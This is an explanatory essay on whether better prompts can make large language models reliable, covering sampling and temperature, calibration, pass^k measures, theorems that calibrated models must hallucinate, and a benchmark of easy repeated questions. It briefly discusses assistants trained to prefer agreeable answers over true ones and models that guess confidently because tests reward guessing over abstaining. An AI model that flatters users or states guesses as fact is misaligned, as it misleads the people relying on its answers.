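# Whether prompting can make large language models reliable

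## How a language model produces an answer, and how the answer can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models. The models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the source the model is working from. They can also give different answers when asked the same question again.

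People who build, study and use these models disagree about how many of these errors a better prompt could prevent. The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers, including any developer instructions that the user can't see. Some people think that poor prompts cause most errors and that better ones would remove them. Others think that errors come from how developers train models and how models generate text, and that no wording will remove them all.

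### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and ever smaller probabilities to thousands of others. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

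The software picks the next token at random, weighted by probability, in a step called sampling. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the piece that the dart hits becomes the next token. A setting called temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one again. Temperatures below 1 lengthen the long pieces at the expense of the short ones, while temperatures above 1 make the pieces more equal. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the longest piece without a throw.

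OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1 by default in the interfaces they offer programmers, according to Aboulalaâ, and several leading models now reject any other sampling settings, so a user cannot always remove the randomness. Even temperature zero leaves a little variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. That order depends on which other requests the machine is handling at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, the last digit can determine which one ranks higher, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B received the same prompt at temperature zero in five different groupings of requests. Four of the outputs matched, and the fifth diverged from them at the 58th token.

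A single implausible token can make the rest of an answer worse, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Developers therefore usually discard the least probable tokens before each draw.

Developers make an assistant in two stages. They first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model continues the user's text rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains. In post-training, the second stage, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then reward answers that people prefer, or that a second network predicts people will prefer. For mathematics, programming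 and similar work, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Post-training changes the model's next-token probabilities, but the finished assistant still uses them to produce text.

### One question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, each a single token, and a model given a certain prompt produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. If A is true, the model is wrong on three runs in ten. This is a sampling error, which means it appears on some runs of the prompt and not on others. A temperature of 0.5 would raise A's share to 84%, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 60%. A temperature of zero would remove the error by making the model choose A every time.

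Now suppose that B is true. The probabilities are the same, but the more probable answer is wrong. The model gives it on seven runs in ten, so the error is systematic. At temperature zero the model gives it on every run, so a user who asks again to check gets the same answer and may take the consistency as a sign that it is true.

How often the likelier answer is true depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% on each of many questions, the likelier answer is right on 70% of them. Sampling would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of runs. Always choosing the likelier answer would therefore raise accuracy by twelve percentage points, and all the remaining errors would be systematic.

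Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the post-training that turns them into assistants tends to damage calibration even where it improves accuracy, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Aboulalaâ cautions that training to predict text pushes a model towards good calibration about which token comes next. This is different from calibration about whether a statement is true, because a falsehood that people often repeat is a likely continuation.

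The figures of 70 and 30 also depend on the prompt, because a model supplies p(answer | prompt), the probability of an answer given that particular prompt. If the question is reworded without changing its meaning, the model might answer A on 40% of runs and B on 60%. If A is true, the model at temperature zero then answers the first wording correctly every time and the second wrongly every time. This dependence on wording is called prompt sensitivity, and running one prompt repeatedly cannot reveal it.

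Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, estimated how often such changes can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model answered wrongly, they tried paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which added information. With ten variants per question, at least one produced the right answer for 62% of the errors. For 2%, the model expressed uncertainty. For the other 36%, no variant worked and the model never expressed doubt. Trying more variants could only shrink this last group, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors for which no such change would produce the right answer. The 62% mixes sampling error with prompt sensitivity, and it counts a question as recoverable after a single success. For the typical question in that group,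 only 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama, so someone who did not already know the answer would have had trouble picking it out.

### Measuring reliability

Reliability, in the strict sense, means giving a correct answer every time, across repeated runs and equivalent wordings. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this, so researchers who run each task several times also report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k attempts. Pass@1 is the same as ordinary accuracy. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps.

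Two imaginary models both score 70%. Model X has a 70% chance of success on every task, while Model Y always solves seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 97% | 34% |
| Model Y | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model X makes only sampling errors. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, and fails three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. Model Y makes only systematic errors, so repeating a task doesn't change the result. In practice nobody knows the true chances, so researchers estimate them by counting successes. If a model solves a task on 7 runs out of 10, there are 120 ways to pick three of those runs, and 35 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 for that task is therefore 35/120, or 29%.

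Current models resemble a mixture of X and Y. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts (pass@1). It solved 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times (pass^20) and succeeded on roughly a third of its attempts at the rest. With the same chance of success on every task, as in Model X, it would have solved almost none of them all twenty times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Some of this variation may come from the test itself, because another model played the customer and could vary its replies.

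*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, found errors like Model Y's. In one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the same failures recurred. All these figures come from repeated runs of the same task, so a model could score perfectly on pass^k and still fail when a user rephrases the request.

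### Three things called prompting

In its narrowest sense, prompting means choosing how to phrase the question, what role to give the model, and whether to ask for reasoning or allow it to decline to answer. Changing the wording shifts the probabilities of A and B but adds no facts about which is true.

Prompting can also mean supplying information. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, includes fetching relevant documents and placing them in the prompt. If a model gives the wrong answer, A, a 70% probability and the right answer, B, 30%, a document that states the answer can raise the probability of B to nearly 100%. This can correct a systematic error, provided someone has found the right document and the model uses it.

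Third, people use "prompting" to mean organising many calls to a model, such as asking the same question ten times and comparing the answers, or passing a draft back for checking. A program around the model then handles part of the task. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls such a program a harness or scaffold in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and notes that a test of an agent tests the model and harness together. In the 70/30 case, taking the most common of many answers has much the same effect as setting the temperature to zero. It removes the error if A is true, but makes the error consistent if B is true.

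Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its models, offers all three kinds of advice. It suggests telling Claude that it may say "I don't know", restricting it to documents the user provides, and running the same prompt several times to look for inconsistencies. Someone who reports that "prompting" stopped a model from hallucinating might have done any of these, and the dispute over prompting is different for each.

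### The two positions

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) test an assumption they call "prompt-as-design", which underlies the first position. The assumption is that the prompt mainly determines what a model does, as if each input led to a nearly fixed output. They find it in the common practice of running a prompt once and taking the result as the model's behaviour. As an explicit case they cite Hu and colleagues, whose DIPPER system gives different prompts to identical copies of a model. Hu and colleagues argue that the prompts, rather than chance in sampling, are the meaningful source of variety.

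OpenAI and Anthropic encourage the same expectation, with reservations. OpenAI defines prompt engineering as writing instructions so that a model "consistently generates content that meets your requirements", though it grants that the output is not deterministic. Anthropic's guide says that giving a model permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information". An earlier version of the guide added that its techniques do not eliminate hallucinations entirely.

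The strongest argument for this side is that models often have the right answer available and that the prompt determines whether they give it. The 62% that Kim and colleagues found supports this, as does their finding that adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced the group of persistent confident errors from 36% to 4%. However, nearly all of those errors became admissions of uncertainty, which make a model safer to use but are not correct answers.

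The second position starts from what training rewards. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a model learns to produce a plausible continuation. When it lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. Aboulalaâ observes that no term in the formula for this training refers to the world. Kalai and Vempala have derived a lower bound on how often a calibrated model must hallucinate about certain kinds of fact. Post-training may add more errors because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one, although *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of training on human feedback as still under debate.

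In Scientific American's 2024 article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Dilek Hakkani-Tür of the University of Illinois pointed out that developers build models to produce an answer even on subjects missing from their training data. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that "there's no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated". Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli had just proved that no language model can learn every computable function, and concluded that every model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kambhampati accepted the proof but thought it too broad to explain much, since models also fail on simple requests that no theorem shows to be impossible for them.

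Aboulalaâ's point about the missing term is strongest for base models. Correctness does enter the training when developers reward a model for mathematics or code that passes an automated check, at least for tasks that can be checked this way. An argument that some errors must remain also doesn't establish how many must remain, or how many of today's errors a better prompt would prevent.

The two sides propose similar remedies. Kambhampati recommends placing models inside a larger system with human or automatic verifiers, and Hakkani-Tür works on models that draw on trusted documents. Anthropic's guide also recommends supplying documents and repeating checks, as ways of prompting Claude. The two sides disagree about whether a user who adds no facts and has no outside check can word a request so that the model gives the true answer every time.

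## The statistical argument that trained models will state some falsehoods

A model trained on text that contains no mistakes can still state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for one kind of fact and worked out roughly how often it has to happen. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule connects this fact to others, so a model that hasn't read it can't work out whether it is true. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

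People often write about what they had for lunch, so a model trained to predict text has to give such sentences some probability. This is useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when the same model generates text, it produces similar sentences, and nearly all of them are false because far more lunches are possible than people have eaten.

The rate depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts, so Kalai and Vempala used an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If half of the lunch reports in the training text occur only once, about half of those that people write next will be missing from it. A calibrated model would then invent about half or more of the lunch reports it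 produces.

The proof covers a simplified case, in which each document holds at most one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods and the model writes without a prompt. It also doesn't explain some familiar hallucinations, such as invented references. Authors, libraries and indexes all list published articles, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. Invented references must have another explanation, such as a network too small to store every title.

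### Producing statements and classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to prompts, abstention and other kinds of error. Vempala was again one of the four researchers, and the other three worked at OpenAI. Nature published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Writing only valid statements should be at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, because a model that does so must in effect have ruled out the invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning any language model into a classifier and relating its classification mistakes to the invalid statements it writes.

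They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The training text comes entirely from V. The classification test then presents statements one at a time. Half of them come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal chances. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, that counts as a verdict of "valid". Anything at or below this threshold counts as "invalid". The following inequality then holds for every model:

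error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a statement from E. The misclassification rate is the share of wrong verdicts in the test. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements above the threshold and the share of the training source made up of those same statements.

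An imaginary world of 1,000 people, whose birthdays come up equally often, illustrates the inequality. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The training text gives 800 of the birthdays. Suppose the model gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is how often they come up. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, so each of those statements gets a probability of 1 in 365,000.

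Used as a classifier, this model accepts the 800 birthdays in its training data and rejects everything else. It misclassifies only the 200 true statements it never saw. Those make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. The ratio |V|/|E| is 0.3%. The 800 accepted statements make up 80% of both the model's output and the training source, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. Counted directly, the error rate is 19.9%, because the model names a birthday for one of the other 200 people on 20% of runs and gets 364 out of 365 of these wrong.

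The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only half of 1/|E| in the classification test, which gives the factor of two. Below the threshold, the misclassified statements are valid ones that the model rejected. In the birthday example, these make up 20% of the training source, so a calibrated model must also put 20% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements can take up very little of that 20%, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must fall on errors.

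### Why ordinary training leads to calibration

The inequality must hold even for models that never make an error. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against several such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A model that always writes "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. It puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of the training source, so δ is close to one and the minimum error rate drops to about zero. In the birthday world, a model that only recites the 800 birthdays in its training data also makes no errors. All of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source, so δ is 20% and the minimum again drops to about zero.

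Both models are bad at predicting text because they assign zero probability to many things that people write. Training a base model discourages this by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over pieces of text, which is large when the model assigns real text a low probability.

Suppose that statements above the threshold make up a share m of a model's output and a share t of the training source. Someone now multiplies the probability of each of these statements by 1 + α and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. The loss changes by

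log(1 + αm) − t × log(1 + α)

which for a small α is about α × (m − t). If m is 90% and t is 80%, making α slightly negative reduces the loss. If m is smaller than t, making α slightly positive does. Only when m equals t, so that δ is zero, does this adjustment bring no improvement. Training should therefore end with a small δ if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The calculation uses the average loss over the whole source of text, however, and developers train on a finite sample of it. A model that had merely memorised its sample could still have a large δ.

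This condition is easy to meet, since even a useless model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. Kalai and Vempala's original condition was stricter. It required that whenever a model gives a group of statements the same probability, that probability match how often those statements occur on average in real text. The 2025 proof needs a match only at a single threshold, so it applies to more models.

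Calibration more commonly means that a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right, and neither condition tests this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use the common meaning when they describe confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration and call for developers to train better-calibrated models. Their position is compatible with Kalai's. A model that has never read a person's birthday can match the statistics of real text perfectly by picking one of 365 dates at random, but if it states that date as fact, its stated confidence is far too high.

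### The singleton rate and a birthday example

The imaginary world had a known number of missing birthdays. For real training text, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is based on Turing's estimate. They count the questions that the training data answers exactly once, excluding "I don't know" answers, and divide by the total number of training examples.

Suppose that the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times. Einstein's appears over and over, but 20 million of the mentions are the only one for that person, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%. For N training examples, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

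error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the term 2/364, the 2 counts the valid responses to a birthday question, the right date and "I don't know", and the 364 counts the wrong dates. The term with N allows for chance in which facts the sample included. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. In their summary, a singleton rate of 20% means hallucinating on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair approximation for very large samples, but with only a million examples the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 8%.

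The number of people mentioned only once matters because it indicates how many others the text never mentions. A model may have memorised the birthdays of those mentioned once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The result also assumes that questions about each person come up in proportion to how often the training source mentions them. Someone who asks only about Einstein will see fewer errors than average, and someone researching obscure relatives will probably see more. Country capitals appear repeatedly in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

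More training data doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of collections, the share of items that occur only once stays about the same as the collection grows, and that developers remove duplicates from training text.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data increased. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theorem, though the simulations were much simpler than the training of a commercial assistant.

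### What the theorem means for prompts

Kalai and Vempala's original proof had no prompts, so a defender of prompting could have argued that it didn't apply to prompted models. The 2025 version includes them by making each example a prompt and a response, and each prompt has its own valid responses and errors. The inequality keeps its form, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

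The error rate in this version is an average over users' prompts, weighted by how often each is sent. A model can therefore answer some prompts perfectly even though its average error rate can't fall below the minimum. The proof assumes that the prompts in the training data come from the same source as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

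The theorem supports sceptics of prompting when the training text omits a fact. It makes the simplifying assumption that the right answer to each question is chosen at random from the possible ones. If neither the training text nor the prompt contains a person's birthday, any date the model names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however carefully the user words the question. The user can reliably get the right answer only by supplying the information, and without it the model has to abstain to be sure of avoiding a wrong one.

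When the training text contains a fact, the theorem allows that a better prompt could get the model to state it correctly. Most of the 62% of errors that Kim and colleagues could reverse without adding information probably involved facts of this kind. The theorem can't predict how often a different prompt will help, because it treats even two wordings of one question as separate questions with unrelated answers.

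Kalai and colleagues give an example of a model answering wrongly even though the prompt told it to respond only if it knew. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, and on three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. This was one question to one model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The same model also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. No fact was missing, but a model might receive the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model, one that represents the task badly. A better method can remove such errors without new information, so the minimum error rate for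 missing birthdays does not apply to them.

### Systems that the theorem does not cover

Kalai and Vempala write in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", although the title is easy to read as a claim about every possible system. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain.

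The database system is consistent with the inequality because its output looks nothing like ordinary text and its δ is large. Post-training can also increase an assistant's δ. It rewards responses for qualities other than resemblance to the training text, so the argument that training keeps δ small no longer applies. The Nature version concludes that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should produce falsehoods less often than the statistics of text would suggest.

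A model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact would never hallucinate, but it would still fall short of reliability in the strict sense. Looking up the missing fact can supply the answer, even if the training text didn't contain it. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors when it summarises a document, because someone could check each sentence against the source and remove the mistakes. Kalai and colleagues add that a search can fail to find the answer, in which case the model must still guess or abstain, and that searching may not help with errors like the miscounted letters.

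Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are. For example, only one in 365 unseen birthday statements is true, so a model that produces them will get nearly all of them wrong, whether or not it is calibrated. Das and Srivastava prove that a model in this setting hallucinates only if it innovates, and that if it innovates, it will almost certainly hallucinate. They also show that more training data does not remove the errors as long as the model keeps innovating.

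The result sets a firm limit only on models that produce new arbitrary facts without looking them up. It assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes anything a model could work out by reasoning. For example, a model can produce a new statement by adding two numbers it has never seen together, and it can be right every time.

### How tests reward guessing

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, the theorem for base models doesn't explain why finished assistants still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues offer a second argument, based on the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even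 if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, each has a 20% chance of guessing right. One model guesses and gets 8 more right, for a score of 68 with 32 errors. The other abstains and scores 60, so it ranks lower despite making no errors. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the first model's score would drop to 36 and the second's would stay at 60. In general, when a test deducts L points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

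Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI's announcement gives an example in which counting only right answers favors the model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model had slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%) but nearly three times as many wrong ones (75% against 26%).

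For the Nature version, the researchers measured whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The table compares the average score per question for a single answer and for this check, first using ordinary accuracy and then subtracting one point for each error.

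| | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, with check | Score with penalty, single answer | Score with penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. Developers would therefore adopt the check if they penalized errors, but not if they selected for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors in the main tests and stating the penalty in each question.

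The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but whether it explains today's hallucinations is less certain. The experiment shows which version of a system scores higher under a given scoring rule. It doesn't show whether changing the tests would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less, or how much of the present error rate comes from pursuing high scores. Developers also don't always pursue the highest score. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions and lost a little accuracy.

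If training has taught a model to guess as students do in exams, a prompt that makes it abstain might undo some of that effect without adding any facts. The theorem about missing facts does not rule this out.

### Arguments from the limits of computation

Other proofs reach a broader conclusion by a different method. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) consider every question that anyone could put to a computer and every function that a computer could in principle calculate. They treat one such function as the truth and say that a model hallucinates if its answer to any question differs from the function's.

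The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can list all the models in a given class as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and list all possible prompts in the same way. We then define the true answer to prompt 0 as something other than what model 0 answers, the true answer to prompt 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one prompt.

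A small change to the argument makes every model wrong infinitely often. The true answer to prompt 10 is now defined as one that none of models 0 to 10 gives, and the true answer to every other prompt is defined in the same way. Such an answer always exists, because finitely many models give only finitely many answers to a prompt. Model 10 is then wrong about prompt 10 and every prompt after it.

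Xu and colleagues argue that no change of prompt can eliminate hallucination, even one that asks the model to reason or to check its own work, because a model with a different prompt is still a computable function. They allow two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database.

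The argument's weakness is that its proof defines the right answers so as to disagree with the models, and nothing suggests that the right answers to questions about medicine or history behave like this. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which would include a forgotten date or a miscounted letter. They do name some natural problems that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of n characters that uses only two symbols. For n = 30 the list has more than a billion entries, so no prompt will get a full answer from a model that has to stop long before the end.

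Banerjee and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model is a program, so it can't answer all such questions correctly. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues also rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and conclude that models can't detect and eliminate their own hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the strongest form of the diagonal argument, claiming that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible and that a second model that corrects the first one's answers would be subject to the same theorem.

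Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute what it means in practice. They prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single set of right answers that every possible model gets wrong on infinitely many prompts. But infinitely many prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that users send the first prompt on a list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt from the 21st onwards is wrong about infinitely many, but users would see an error less than once in a million tries.

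Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, whatever the true answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. As the data grows, the chance that a question is unfamiliar shrinks towards zero. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation.

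This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, but it is not evidence that errors are rare in existing models. The amount of data the program needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of just 26 letters and a space allows more than 10²⁸ prompts of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be huge, and that their method can't work with much less data without assumptions about the structure of language. They also assume that every training answer is correct and that users' questions come from the same source as the training questions.

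In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) study the rate of errors in an abstract task where an algorithm sees more and more valid sentences from an unknown language and must produce valid ones of its own. Earlier work asked whether the algorithm eventually stops making errors. Panigrahi and Wei allow errors to continue forever if they are rare enough, and show that the permitted rate determines which collections of languages the algorithm can handle. It can handle some collections at one error rate but not at a lower one, so a proof that errors never stop does not establish how frequent they must be.

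Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that training data comes from the same source that defines the truth. Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside because they describe it, inaccurately, as concerning training data that differs from the real world. The two results agree once we account for the amount of data. Suzuki's memorising program fails on questions it has never seen, and the singleton rate estimates how often such questions come up. With unlimited data, that rate could fall to nearly zero. But if a fifth of the birthday mentions in a real collection are the only one for that person, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern someone the training text left out.

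## The same question asked repeatedly

Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains everything they need to answer correctly. One way to study these errors is to ask very easy questions over and over. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Humanity's First Exam*, whose title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

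One of the questions comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Questions without pictures ask a model, for example, to put a list in order or to write text that follows strict formatting rules.

### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

The researchers collected social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes and used the posts to work out which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions, each testing a single skill. A question had to be easy to explain and easy to answer without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd.

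In May and June 2026, the researchers also asked each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, every candidate question four times, and kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. They then wrote four variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. At least one model from a panel of seven had to fail each variant.

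A variant tests the same skill at about the same difficulty, but its correct answer can differ. In the neon-sign family, one variant asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and another asks about the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. A family is a set of very similar tasks, unlike Brittlebench, a separate test of prompt sensitivity that rewords the same task.

Four people then answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers dropped 64 of the 315 families because fewer than three of the four got the original right. They dropped another 115 for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults, and removed one variant from each remaining family. The finished test has 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

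Because of this selection, the scores describe questions known to cause model errors, and error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. However, the selection relied mainly on older models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished writing questions, so those models' mistakes didn't determine which questions were included at that stage. The researchers later used their answers to help find faulty questions and decide which variants to drop.

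The questions are easy for people, who answered the 136 original ones correctly 90.8% of the time, but all four people were correct on only 86 of them. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried the variants, so the models' consistency can't be compared with people's.

### How the scoring works

Each model answered each prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. The models had no search or other tools and no developer instructions, and ran with each company's default sampling settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the answers with the reference answers. Refusals and unfinished answers counted as failures, but 95% of failures were wrong answers.

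The researchers estimated pass^4 for each prompt from how many of its six answers were correct. The estimate is 100% if all six were correct, 33% if five were, 7% if four were, and zero if three or fewer were.

The main score, family pass^4, multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that a model would answer each prompt correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. One mistake among a family's 24 answers cuts its score to a third. Single mistakes on two different prompts cut it to a ninth, and three mistakes on the same prompt cut it to zero.

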